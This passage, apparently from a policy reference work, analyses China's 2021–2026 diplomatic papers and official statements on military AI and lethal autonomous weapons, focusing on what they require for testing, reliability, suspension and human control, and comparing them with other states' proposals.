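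The position paper again asks only for "necessary" training of operators. Training is the easiest of these duties for an army to document, because it can list the courses it ran and the soldiers who attended. To show that the training worked, the army would also have to test how operators handle a jammed link or a doubtful target, and set a passing score.

### Risk management

Under the third heading, China recommends "tiered and categorized regulation", meaning that governments sort military AI systems by type and risk and regulate each group differently. This could be useful for testing, since a program that schedules truck repairs needs less evidence than a drone that selects targets. A government could require 20 trials for the program and several thousand for the drone.

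Officials need criteria to sort systems this way, and China named none, though scholars had begun to discuss some. Zhu Rongsheng, a researcher at CISS, observed the day after the submission that various schemes for tiering AI weapons had elements in common. They would prohibit machines that can evolve on their own and attack people autonomously, and they would keep AI out of nuclear weapons. Chinese and American experts had presented several such schemes at Tsinghua on 4 December. These ideas describe only the top tier, however, and do not specify how much proof an evaluator should require for systems in lower tiers.

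The clause on "premature use" comes closer than any other to requiring tests. Under it, countries should not be too quick to use any technology "that may cause serious consequences". An army can know that a technology is ready only by gathering evidence about how it behaves, so the clause makes little sense without some form of evaluation. A commander who fielded the radar-hunting drone after a single successful flight could be criticized under it.

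China did not say what counts as maturity, such as how many test flights a drone needs, or who decides. An army under pressure from a rival has a strong incentive to decide that its drone is ready. The condition about serious consequences doesn't narrow the clause much either, because weapons are meant to have serious consequences, though China presumably meant unintended ones.

The remaining duties are to research AI's potential risks and to take "necessary measures" against proliferation. The research could include trials that look for failures, such as flying the drone against radars that were not in its training data, but it could also consist only of seminars.

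### How officials presented the paper

On 14 December, a Xinhua reporter asked Wang Wenbin, a foreign ministry spokesman, for the background to the paper (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on December 14, 2021*, 2021). Wang called AI technologies "highly relevant" to the discussions of LAWS, which connected the paper to talks it doesn't mention. He also said China was advocating the principle of "AI for good" and encouraging countries to develop military AI responsibly. This language is milder than the "must" in the paper.

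Wang repeated the formula of security, reliability and manageability but applied it to "AI's development". That phrase is even less specific than the paper's "AI technologies", and neither refers to a particular weapon that someone could test at a range.

Li had told the conference that the paper offered solutions on how to develop and use military AI. *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021), an opinion article in the state-run China Daily, praised China's role and presented the paper as another effort by China to lead international security governance. Neither Li's remarks, as Xinhua reported them, nor Wang's answer addressed how to evaluate a weapon.

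### Restraint or principles

*China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (The Next Web, 2021) called the paper "gibberish" two weeks later and criticized China for not mentioning any restriction on machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves. This criticism is overstated. The article quotes a passage on ethics but leaves out the sentence that weapons must be under human control, which on any ordinary reading would restrict at least some of those machines. The article is correct, however, that the paper bans no class of weapon.

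A better objection is that a government could hardly ever be shown to have broken these rules. An army might field a drone with a neural network after 22 flights, with an abort command that fails half the time under jamming and crews who have had one afternoon of training. Its government could reply that reliability has improved since the prototype, that engineers are making efforts on the radio link, and that the crews received the necessary training. It could also say that the drone is under human control because an officer decides when to launch. Critics could fairly call the drone premature, but they would have no agreed figure to cite.

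Others thought the paper was mainly about reputation. *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, described it as a call for debate through which China wanted to appear responsible. Megha Pardhi, an analyst quoted by The Next Web, suggested that China might also fear falling behind other powers. Either motive is plausible, but even if a government makes a promise for the sake of its image, other governments can hold it to that promise if the wording is specific enough.

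One defence of the paper is that this criticism treats a list of principles as if it were a finished set of rules. Under rules-making, China asks countries to hold dialogues and contribute to "AI governance frameworks and norms based on broad consensus". In 2025 China described the paper as offering systematic views and suggestions (系统性看法建议), a much weaker description than a code. Zhu of CISS proposed that Beijing and Washington use the paper in official talks about their principles, alongside the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. He noted that a Pentagon unit had just issued guidelines for applying those principles to prototype design and purchasing, an example of how general principles can be turned into practical requirements.

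In *中国裁军大使李松在日内瓦裁谈会9月8日全会上的发言*, a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, Li (2020) also proposed that states first create an authoritative international mechanism to assess the military uses and risks of new technologies, then explore negotiating rules based on its assessments. This sequence fits the idea that China regarded the 2021 paper as an early step.

In 2020 China proposed an international assessor, outside any single government, that would study technologies rather than test individual weapons. The 2021 paper did not repeat this proposal and instead asked countries to enhance their own capacities for assessment. It did call for a "universal international regime", which might one day include such a body. But the meaning of "regime" is uncertain, because Wang called the same goal a "mechanism". The English version of *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International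 Peace and Security* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses "framework" where the Chinese has 机制, usually translated as "mechanism". The wording matters because "regime" suggests a treaty with obligations, whereas a mechanism could be a yearly meeting.

Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI strategy, doubted in 2022 that China's calls for dialogue would lead to much. In *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, he wrote that the Pentagon had twice asked the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to discuss AI risks, and that the PLA had refused both times to put the subject on the agenda. He added that China's foreign ministry cannot easily speak for the PLA, which belongs to the Communist Party rather than the government. He also wrote that the US government knew very little about how robust Chinese test and evaluation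 was.

Allen's account comes from one side of those exchanges. A military that refuses bilateral talks with its main rival might also still accept rules that many states negotiate in Geneva. His point about the two institutions is harder to dismiss. Diplomats could draft principles on their own, but any later rules on trials, abort rates or readiness would need the agreement of the people who run the test ranges. The 2021 paper gives those people no part in writing such rules and sets no date for starting.

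The 2021 position paper makes more sense as a statement of principles than as an empty document. Negotiators could later add a required number of trials, a pass mark or an assessor to its clauses on premature use, tiered regulation and capacity for assessment.

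## The 2022 working paper on acceptable and unacceptable weapons

Seven months after submitting its paper on military AI, China went back to lethal autonomous weapons and proposed sorting them into two classes, one to ban and one to regulate. Varella and Pytlak (2022), in *Building a foundation to protect humanity*, report that a Chinese diplomat previewed the idea at an informal online meeting in late June 2022. He said China supported a binding treaty but knew the expert group was divided on the issue. China therefore wanted a new CCW protocol to ban "unacceptable" weapons first. The group could then work out how to regulate the "acceptable" ones, possibly in a second treaty.

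The written version, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), is UN document CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.6 ("WP.6" from here on) and has fifteen numbered paragraphs. The UN issued it only in English. In July, China (2022) circulated an earlier copy with the same wording, labelled "Unofficial Translation", so the Chinese terms behind words such as "manageable" are uncertain.

China first asked the group to concentrate on "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload". In its view, a reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern, however autonomous it is, because its autonomy plays no part in the "killing chain", the sequence of steps that ends in an attack. But two paragraphs later China names observation as the first step in that chain, which would make reconnaissance part of it. If an unarmed drone's software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and a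 gun crew fires because it trusts the report, the drone's error kills people.

### The weapons to ban

In paragraph 11, China reuses its five characteristics from 2018: lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate killing (formerly "indiscriminate effect") and evolution. It writes that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" these five. This could mean that weapons with other bad features might also be unacceptable, which would let the class grow. It could also mean that an unacceptable weapon must have all five characteristics and perhaps more, so that each added characteristic would shrink the class. For example, if negotiators added targeting people as a sixth requirement, a weapon with the original five that targets only vehicles would no longer be unacceptable.

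Paragraph 12 favours the narrower reading. There, China proposes a ban only on systems "with all of the five characteristics", again citing the protocol on blinding lasers as a model. The delegation confirmed this on 25 July 2022, when Canada asked whether the emphasis on lethality might allow non-lethal weapons. Acheson (2022), in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, reports that China insisted the five characteristics must be taken together and therefore saw no problem with including lethality. This reply supports Canada's concern, because a weapon that maims people without killing them would escape the ban even if it had the other four characteristics.

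China's 2022 paper may help evaluators decide when an autonomous weapon's task begins, which the 2018 definition left open. Anand and Puscas (2023), in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a comparison for the UN's disarmament research institute, suggest that the task consists of the killing chain. China lists the chain's links as observation, orientation, decision and action. On that reading, an evaluator could check whether a person can intervene at each link. But China also included unnamed "other critical links" and did not say whether an operator who only watches the video feed is intervening in observation.

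### The weapons to regulate

Under paragraph 13, acceptable weapons may have a high degree of autonomy but are "always under human control". China explains that this means people can use the weapons in a "secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner" and suspend them at any time, and that the weapons comply with the basic principles of the law of war, such as distinction and proportionality.

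In the 2022 working paper, human control includes the power to stop a weapon, which the 2021 position paper left uncertain. The 2022 paper is also stricter. In 2021 China asked only for efforts to make suspension possible, but under the 2022 paper people can suspend any acceptable weapon.

China still gave no measure for any of these properties. It also added "credible" to its usual wording without explaining how a credible weapon differs from a reliable one. The word may be a translation of 可信 ("trustworthy"), which would be no easier to test.

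Paragraph 15 repeats the 2021 requests for self-restraint in research and for "necessary" human-machine interaction. It makes training a firmer duty, saying that the people who develop and use these weapons "must receive comprehensive and systematic training". In 2021 China asked only for necessary training of operators. China also dropped the principle that humans bear final responsibility and its request for an accountability mechanism. The 2022 paper has no passage emphasizing human accountability, although Anand and Puscas credit it with this emphasis.

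Under paragraph 14, countries should decide on "their own specific measures and implementation mechanism" in light of their national situation. China suggested that they compare experience through case studies and scenario workshops. A workshop could be useful if officers from several armies worked through the same case of a jammed radio link and compared what each would accept as suspension. But an army that did not take part could still classify its own weapon as acceptable or unacceptable, design the trials and keep the results secret.

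### A weapon in neither class

The two classes do not cover every weapon. The example below, and the analysis of it, are this reference's own.

Suppose an army buys a loitering munition, which circles and dives like the radar-hunting drone. The munition has no radio receiver, so nobody can recall it after launch. It attacks only one model of armoured vehicle, and its engineers have frozen its software so it does not learn.

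| China's wording | The munition |
|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes, the warhead can kill a vehicle's crew |
| Autonomy | Yes, if the task begins at launch |
| Impossibility of termination | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No, it attacks one type of vehicle |
| Evolution | No |
| People can suspend it at any time | No |

The munition lacks two of the five characteristics, so it is not unacceptable. It is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. Better test results would not put it in either class, even if it ignored every other kind of vehicle in a thousand trials.

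Many other weapons would also fall into neither class. Among lethal weapons, if each of the other four characteristics is either present or absent, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Only the one with all four is unacceptable. An acceptable weapon has to be stoppable and cannot kill indiscriminately, but China does not directly exclude either of the other two characteristics, so at most four combinations are acceptable. That leaves at least eleven in neither class. This counts combinations rather than actual weapons, and no army would want to build some of them.

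A weapon with an unreliable abort command has the same problem. "No way to terminate" describes a weapon whose command never works, and "can be suspended at any time", read strictly, describes one whose command always works. Real weapons fall between the two, and trials could not prove that a command always works even if it did. Without an agreed success rate, an evaluator would have to leave nearly every stoppable weapon out of both classes or ignore the words "at any time".

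### How China could answer

The delegation told Canada that the five features belong together, which weakens the argument that the paper's phrase "not limited to" leaves states free to add the munition to the banned class. In any case, few governments would want to ban a weapon for being selective and impossible to recall, since many missiles already in service are both.

China asked the group to distinguish automatic weapons from autonomous ones but offered no way to tell them apart. The defender could also argue that the munition is automatic because a person chose its search area and target type, so it falls entirely outside the scheme and there is no gap. But if those choices are enough to make a weapon automatic, the scheme would apply to very few weapons.

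A better defence is that paragraph 13 sets rules for every autonomous weapon the ban does not cover. The munition would then be regulated but in breach of the rules, and the army would have to fit a receiver or leave the munition in storage. This matches the diplomat's plan in June to ban one class and then discuss rules for the other. However, it requires a strained reading of "acceptable", which would have to include weapons that break the rules for acceptable weapons. It would also require every army, including the PLA, to modify or retire the autonomous weapons it cannot stop. Because paragraph 14 leaves the measures to each country, the army that owns the munition would decide whether it had complied.

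Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden avoided the gap in a paper for the same session. They proposed to outlaw fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate "other lethal weapons systems featuring autonomy", as Acheson quotes them. Because of the word "other", the rules cover any lethal autonomous weapon that the ban does not.

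According to Anand and Puscas, these states also wanted people to be able to deactivate a weapon when necessary, "unless technically not feasible". The exception would probably cover the munition. It also gives manufacturers a reason to leave out the receiver and then claim that deactivation is infeasible, so it would need its own limit. The seven states also asked for "appropriate testing and certification procedures" during development to establish how reliable and predictable a system is. China did not ask for such procedures.

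### The principles of the United States and five other states

Testing is more prominent still in *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), which Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States first presented in March 2022. The paper lists twelve good practices for human-machine interaction. One is "conducting rigorous testing and evaluation of systems" to ensure that they "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments", which describes an operational trial. Another is training operators and commanders to understand the limits of a system's autonomy in realistic conditions.

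The six states want risk assessments to be "part of the design, development, testing, and deployment cycle". They name the risks to consider, including civilian casualties, loss of control and "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on the wrong target. For the loitering munition, engineers would consider before building it what happens when civilians drive a captured vehicle of the model it targets, and then include that case in the trials.

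The 2022 working paper is most demanding on certification. It says that, "where feasible and appropriate", states must develop "verifiability and certification procedures covering all likely or intended use scenarios". Covering all these scenarios would be a very large task, because a munition would need trials in towns, snow, smoke and heavy traffic. However, the qualifier means an army could argue that a difficult scenario was not feasible to test.

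The six states do not specify a number of trials, an acceptable failure rate or an outside evaluator. Governments would apply the practices "as appropriate" in their own systems and share experience voluntarily. Acheson reports that Switzerland said the principles seemed to "float in space" and that voluntary measures could supplement binding rules but not replace them. An analysis from Tsinghua CISS describes the group's approach as a relatively loose and voluntary list. That description is fair, but China's paragraph 14 is just as permissive. Anand and Puscas also note this similarity between the two texts.

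The proposals differ more in what they ban and what they require of the remaining weapons. The six states ask for no new ban and restate the existing rule against using inherently indiscriminate weapons. Under that rule, this one defect makes a weapon unlawful, whether or not it also learns. The six states also don't require that people be able to recall a weapon, so the munition could meet their requirements with limits on its search area and flight time, or with a self-destruct mechanism. China therefore asked for more on suspension, while the six states were far more specific about testing.

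China had already accepted the wording on testing, because the six states took "rigorous testing and evaluation of systems" from the expert group's 2019 consensus report. Varella and Pytlak report that the United States counted eight of the twelve practices as language from earlier group documents. The omission from WP.6 is therefore poor evidence that China opposed testing, although its diplomats could have used the agreed wording and did not. Neither "test" nor "verification" appears in WP.6, and "evaluation" appears only in the request for criteria.

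The United Kingdom asked harder questions in a separate proposal for a manual on the law. According to Anand and Puscas, it asked what kind of testing is needed, what failure rate is acceptable, and how machine learning "in the wild" would affect test and evaluation. It also asked whether a weapon that learns needs a new legal review and how commanders might abort its use. Answers would have given both China's proposal and the six-state text standards to measure against, but the United Kingdom left the questions for states to settle later.

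### Mako's criticism

In a March 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, Gerald Mako calls China's position "an undeniably comfortable one with little risk". He argues that because a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, the ban would not cover a wide range of systems, many of which China is developing. Such systems could still fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers, or become unpredictable in cluttered surroundings. He adds that it becomes harder to decide who is responsible for an unlawful attack when a weapon is almost fully autonomous.

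His main point is right, and the loitering munition illustrates it. Even if its software often confused the armoured vehicle with a school bus, the munition would not be attacking "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets", so it would remain outside the ban.

Mako is less accurate about the weapons that China would regulate. He writes that a weapon that lacks any of the five characteristics can be autonomous as long as there is "appropriate" human involvement, and he attributes the phrase "meaningful human control" to China. Neither phrase is in WP.6, and in 2016 China had criticized "meaningful human control" as vague. On paper, China's conditions for acceptable weapons are stricter than he suggests, since people must be able to suspend the weapons at any time. But only the country that owns a weapon would enforce those conditions.

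In the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026), Mako describes Atlas, a swarm system in which one operator directs up to 96 fixed-wing drones. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation demonstrated it in March 2026 and claims that the drones can tell targets apart and divide tasks among themselves. If that is true, Atlas falls outside the 2022 paper's "unacceptable" category, because its drones discriminate between targets and have an operator. Whether it is acceptable depends partly on whether the operator can halt any one of the 96 drones at any moment, even while the enemy is jamming the link. Testers could measure that, but the 2022 paper doesn't specify how many failures would be too many.

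### What is known of China's legal reviews

China has been bound to review new weapons since it ratified Additional Protocol I, which Mako's *Compliance by Design III* dates to 1983. The paper also notes that article 70 of China's National Defense Law affirms the duty to observe treaties, and that Chinese military standards and directives refer to the principles of the law of war. Unlike many Western states, however, China does not publish detailed review procedures, so outsiders cannot tell at what stage lawyers see a new weapon, whether they receive its test data, or whether they have ever rejected one.

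Mako also looked for signs of legal advice in the weapons themselves. He found little public evidence that the makers of China's export drones had included abort functions or automated target discrimination from the first designs, or that AI targeting systems had received early legal vetting. China's military could still be reviewing its weapons thoroughly in secret, but other governments have to rely on China's assurances. Mako concedes that Western systems are not uniformly transparent, though he considers their reviews more institutionalized and more open to outside scrutiny.

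WP.6 adds nothing on this subject. Anand and Puscas found that most of the 2022 proposals cover legal reviews but that China's does not mention them explicitly. Its closest reference is a call to manage the "legal" risks of AI. In 2016, China objected to relying on national reviews because they vary and bind nobody. The same objection applies to its own plan for regulating acceptable weapons under paragraph 14.

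ICRC (2019), a Chinese perspective on the law of AI weapons published on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, argued that states should provide legal advisers to designers and programmers. It also urged states to develop national laws and procedures, "in particular transparency mechanisms", with the countries most advanced in AI setting an example. China was certainly one of those countries by 2022. Its diplomats could have described its review procedure, as Australia did in 2018, without revealing the results of any review.

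### The argument from legitimate defence

China explains in paragraph 9 why it would ban so little. It argues that a weapon may have autonomous functions at some links of the killing chain without being indiscriminate, so general bans or restrictions could weaken countries' legitimate defences and even their right to use the technology peacefully.

The argument works well against a ban on autonomy as such. A ship's defensive gun may have to track and shoot at a missile faster than any sailor could react. Software that finds targets but leaves the decision to an officer might even reduce mistakes. Britain shared China's concern. Varella and Pytlak report that it warned in June 2022 that too much regulation could keep AI from helping armies follow the law.

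It also explains why China would not ban a weapon because of a single characteristic. A ban on every weapon that cannot be recalled would cover the munition and many missiles, and a ban on every lethal weapon would be absurd.

But the argument does not justify requiring all five. No army needs a weapon that kills "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" for its legitimate defence, whether or not the weapon also learns. China could have proposed banning any autonomous weapon that kills indiscriminately and any that people cannot stop from acquiring new ways to kill. Defensive guns and selective munitions would have remained legal, so the purpose of paragraph 9 does not require that a banned weapon also evolve.

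### The missing evaluation criteria

China seems to have recognized that its categories needed work. In paragraph 12, it encouraged "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution" because the technology was still developing, but it did not say who should write them or by when. The criteria would be used to decide whether a weapon belongs in the banned class, not whether it works. China also asked for criteria on only these two characteristics, although termination needs one too, for example to classify a weapon whose abort command works half the time.

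Negotiators could write such criteria. A criterion for autonomy might require evaluators to record, for each link in the killing chain, whether a person can change the outcome and how many seconds that person has. For evolution, one might limit how many of 500 recorded scenes a weapon may classify differently after a month in service. Negotiators would argue over the numbers, but test engineers could check whether a weapon met the criteria.

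The six states doubted that a purely technical approach would be enough, because it is difficult to define "a general threshold level of autonomy" by technical criteria alone. Autonomy is a matter of degree, varies between the functions of one weapon and looks different as technology advances. They based this argument on the expert group's 2018 report, so China had previously accepted something close to it. China could reply that criteria need not be general. Its 2022 working paper had also suggested that states regulate weapons according to different scenarios and degrees of autonomy.

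China is not known to have published any evaluation criteria since then. Its November 2025 paper to the CCW parties contains none. In that paper, China cites its papers on military AI and on AI ethics as examples of its contributions, but not the 2022 paper. A month earlier, a statement published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still called for consensus on "working characterisations" and on the scope of regulation before negotiations on a binding instrument. Mako wrote in March 2026 that the five-part threshold had not changed through the 2025 sessions and that no new working papers had appeared in the group's consultations by early 2026.

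Other governments had little reason to write the criteria on China's behalf. Anand and Puscas found that several of the 2022 proposals used a broad definition, like the Red Cross's, that does not depend on evolution. China had more reason than anyone else to draft the criteria, because it had made agreement on definitions a condition for a treaty and had chosen a definition that evaluators could not apply without them.

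## Official statements from late 2022 to mid-2026

China wrote far more about evaluation in its next paper for the convention than it had in July 2022, but the paper was about AI in general rather than weapons. Li Song submitted it to the yearly meeting of the CCW parties on 16 November 2022, according to China Justice Observer. Over the next three and a half years, Chinese officials kept asking for reliable AI and human control but mentioned testing only occasionally. They did not repeat in any of their main texts that people must be able to halt a weapon at any time.

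### Evaluation in papers on AI in general

The Chinese central government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) calls on governments to "strengthen pre-use study and evaluations" of AI products and services and to monitor their quality during use. Neither the 2021 position paper nor the 2022 working paper called for both. An army that did both with the radar-hunting drone would test it before delivery and might notice if it began to behave differently after its fifteenth flight.

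The ethics paper also says governments should require developers to improve reliability when they design, build and apply algorithms, and to gradually make AI "verifiable, regulatable, traceable, predictable and trustworthy". A test engineer could base tests on "verifiable" and "predictable", but "gradually" sets no deadline.

China's 2021 warning about premature use applied to countries themselves. The ethics paper repeats the warning but asks governments to impose it on research and development bodies. For weapons, this is not enough, because the army decides when to field them, even though a developer can hold back a prototype.

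China became more specific about training, stating that relevant personnel should fully understand what an AI system does, its limitations and its possible consequences. An examiner could check this by asking drone crews which civilian radars their drone tends to mistake for military ones.

Li submitted the ethics paper to a weapons convention, and in 2025 China listed it among the papers containing its proposals for regulating military AI. It would therefore be hard for an army to argue that the passages on evaluation do not apply to it, although China's recommendations in the paper do not mention weapons and use the phrase "products and services", which does not normally describe missiles.

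The next text, also a general one, was China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. In its one sentence about the military, China asks all countries, especially major ones, to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to developing and using AI. The sentence does not mention reliability, assessment, suspension or training, and its call for prudence only loosely covers premature use. In a separate paragraph on AI in general, China proposes "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and asks developers to keep AI under human control.

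Chinese diplomats soon applied that paragraph's clause on human control to the military. In a reply on autonomous weapons that the United Nations received in May 2024, China described the initiative as asking countries to be prudent with military AI, "ensuring that artificial intelligence is always under human control". The 2023 text doesn't connect human control to military AI. China's description left out the testing system.

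### Testing in the April 2025 submission

China included the testing system in a paper on military AI in April 2025. The paper was its reply to General Assembly resolution 79/239, which had asked governments for their views on what military AI means for peace and security. The English version published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeats the 2023 clause on testing almost word for word. That clause was a substantive addition to the wording of 2021 and 2022.

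The three official versions of the clause differ. The Chinese text has 风险评估测试体系, literally a system for risk assessment and testing. On the most natural reading, engineers would measure how risky a weapon is, for example how often a drone dives at an airport radar. The foreign ministry's English version describes a system "based on AI risk levels", which suggests that riskier weapons would get more testing. The United Nations translated the phrase as "a testing and assessment system", with no mention of risk. A good system would do both, since nobody can sort weapons by risk without first assessing them, but negotiators working from different versions could easily misunderstand each other.

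It is also unclear who would run the system. China writes that "we should promote" it, then turns in the next sentence to what each country should do under its own laws. This contrast suggests a joint effort, though China names no organization and gives no date. A joint system would probably meet resistance. Egypt's reply to the same resolution warned against "arbitrary international oversight mechanisms".

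China mentions reliability twice in the submission. In the opening, it says it wants AI to remain "secure, reliable, and controllable". Later it asks countries to improve laws, ethical guidelines, education and training "so as to enhance the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI technologies". China mentions testing in the preceding sentence but does not list it among the ways to make AI reliable. Ethical guidelines will not raise a drone's success rate from 80% to 90%, but trials would at least show engineers which flights failed.

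Elsewhere in its proposals, China holds humans ultimately responsible, requires human control of relevant weapon systems, and asks for "forward-looking risk assessment and personnel training". At a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, a Chinese delegate had already encouraged countries to strengthen risk assessment and personnel training, Global Times reported. "Personnel" could include operators, engineers and the officials who accept test results, so the phrase is broader and vaguer than the 2021 reference to operator training. The submission does not mention premature use or suspension.

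### The autumn of 2025

China addressed the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, in October 2025. The *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) asks countries to show restraint in developing AI weapons and to ensure that the military use of AI is "safe, reliable and controllable". It does not mention assessment, suspension, premature use or human control, and the only training it describes is for clearing mines.

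China (2025) submitted a working paper, CCW/MSP/2025/WP.15 ("WP.15"), to that November's meeting of the CCW parties. It has even less substance, and one of its nine paragraphs is mainly about AI. In that paragraph, China asks that military AI serve peace, comply with the law of war and keep civilian casualties low. WP.15 makes no commitment on reliability, testing, suspension, premature use or operator training. Human control is missing here too, although China calls its approach "people centered".

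WP.15 is dated 27 November, after the meeting had ended. That day the Chinese government issued a white paper on arms control, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also published. Its passage on military AI sets the aim of "safe, reliable and controllable" applications and calls for human control of all relevant weapon systems "to prevent unauthorized actions". Testers could count unauthorized actions if they had a list of authorized ones, but the white paper does not call for such a list.

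The white paper also stresses the need for "a quality control system and risk response mechanism". In a factory, quality control means checking that each item matches the design. Such checks would catch a drone with a broken receiver, but not a neural network that mistakes civilian radars for military ones, because every copy would have the same fault and still match the design. The Chinese term may well be broader than the English, but the white paper does not explain it.

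In the same white paper, Chinese officials call for a binding protocol on biological weapons "with an effective verification mechanism", and report that China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024. Those inspectors check whether a state is complying with the treaty, not whether a weapon works. In the passage on military AI, the officials propose no outside check of either kind.

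### Why the commitments thinned out

The table gives the wording of each text. Suspension appears in none of them and premature use appears only in the ethics paper, so the table has no column for either.

| Text | Reliability | Assessment or testing | Training on AI | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics paper, November 2022 | "transparency, explainability and reliability" | "pre-use study and evaluations" | "institutionalized training on AI ethics" | "always under the control of humans" |
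| Initiative, October 2023, military sentence | None | None | None | None |
| Initiative, general part | "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable" | "testing and assessment system" | None | "always remains under human control" |
| Submission, April 2025 | "secure, reliable, and controllable" | "testing and assessment system" | "personnel training on AI" | "must be under human control" |
| First Committee statement, October 2025 | "safe, reliable and controllable" | None | None | None |
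| White paper, November 2025 | "safe, reliable and controllable" | "quality control system" | "military ethics and security education" | "under human control" |
| WP.15, November 2025 | None | None | None | None |

Lack of space explains some of the gaps. WP.15 had to cover mines, the convention's membership and the coming Review Conference, and the white paper released the same day shows that China had not abandoned reliability or human control. But the October statement had just as much to cover and still included "safe, reliable and controllable". Lack of space also doesn't explain why the April submission omits suspension, since that paper deals only with military AI.

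The choice of forum better explains that omission. An abort command matters for a weapon, but resolution 79/239 also covers software that only advises commanders, and Egypt noted in its reply that the resolution was meant for areas other than LAWS. China told the First Committee that the CCW was the best place to discuss LAWS, so its diplomats may have been saving their wording on suspension for Geneva. Two facts count against this explanation. The 2021 paper was also about military AI in general, yet it included suspension. Li had also presented the ethics paper, which has more on evaluation than any of the later texts, at the same yearly meeting that received WP.15.

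The forum seems to affect what China will sign. In February 2026 officials from 85 countries met at a military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain, where the proposed declaration called for robust risk assessments and personnel training. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) reported that China did not sign, although its delegate had encouraged both measures in Seoul. The declaration was not binding, so signing would have committed China to little. One possible reason is that China, according to the white paper, objects to rules written by "certain country blocs" and wants the UN to lead.

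A list of documents on the Ministry of Foreign Affairs website also gives some evidence of a change of emphasis. The page, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, is kept by the ministry's Arms Control Department and lists seven documents from November 2022 to September 2025. Only the April 2025 submission has "military" in its title, and the other six concern AI ethics, development and governance in general. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, reads the white paper as a sign that Beijing wants to shape new security norms across space, cyberspace and AI. A government with that aim has reason to prefer broad principles that many states can endorse. But the list may partly reflect how the ministry files its papers, since it omits both the 2021 position paper and the 2022 working paper.

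Officials have not withdrawn the older commitments. WP.15 and the white paper both cite the 2021 position paper, so officials may regard it as the standing text and see no need to repeat it. This is the most plausible explanation for the gaps. However, neither document cites the 2022 paper, which is stricter on suspension, so both refer readers to the weaker version.

### Military speakers

Military officers have said less in public about testing than diplomats have, though they might be expected to know more about it. At the defence ministry's November 2023 briefing, Wu Qian spoke of avoiding the "misuse, abuse and malicious use" of weapon systems. These are faults of the user, and testing the systems does little to prevent them.

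On 11 March 2026, Jiang Bin, another spokesman for China's Ministry of National Defense, came closer to describing a technical risk when a reporter asked him about American demands for unrestricted military use of AI and about its use against Venezuela and Iran. In the ministry's *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*, Jiang warned that giving algorithms power over life and death could lead to "technological runaway" and bring the disasters of the film *The Terminator* to life. Engineers can look for early signs of runaway by putting a weapon in situations its designers did not foresee and recording whether it stays within its limits. Jiang proposed UN-led governance and stronger "risk prevention and control", but did not mention trials.

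The ministry's English version is firmer than the Chinese. It adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control", while in the Chinese Jiang says only that people should lead in military applications of AI (由人主导). Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) put the added clause in its first sentence, so foreign readers saw a commitment on weapons that Chinese readers did not. Similarly, the English version of Wu's 2023 answer has "absolute human control" where the Chinese has "always". The Chinese text is therefore the better starting point for establishing what the ministry has promised.

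Major General Meng Xiangqing spoke at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly security forum in Singapore, on 30 May 2026. *Key Sino-US consensus highlighted* (Jiang Chenglong, 2026) reports that he led a delegation of PLA experts. Global Times reported that he wanted humans to keep the final decision over weapon systems and warned of a "rules vacuum" in the military field. He also cited the 2021 position paper and supported a binding instrument "when conditions are mature".

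Meng said China opposes developing, as well as using, lethal intelligent weapons that lack human control. The ban that Chinese diplomats supported in 2018 covered only use. A general's answer at a conference does not change treaty policy, and Meng did not define "human control". But a ban on development would require evidence much earlier than a ban on use, because someone would have to assess a prototype before it reached the troops.

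Meng's phrase about the final decision is closer to human judgment than to suspension. For the radar-hunting drone, the final decision could be the officer's order to launch or the drone's choice to dive at a particular signal. If it is the choice to dive, the drone would be unacceptable no matter how well its abort command worked. Meng did not say which he meant, or how an army could show that its officers were really deciding.

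None of the three officers described an evaluation, a reliability standard or a readiness requirement. The only recent references close to the subject, to a testing system and a quality control system, are in papers the government issued through civilian channels. The officers' omissions are weak evidence about what happens on the test ranges, because two were press spokesmen, the third led a delegation of scholars, and none spoke for the equipment system that runs the trials.

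Chinese diplomat Shen Jian was no more specific two weeks later, when he spoke in Geneva on 15 June 2026 at the start of the first UN meeting devoted to military AI and its effects on peace and security. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that many participants worried about AI errors and malfunctions, and about faster combat that leaves people less time to judge. According to a summary from Fudan University, Shen gave priority to risk prevention and said that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times. The summary mentions no proposal for finding errors before a weapon enters service.

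## The 2026 expert group text and the Review Conference

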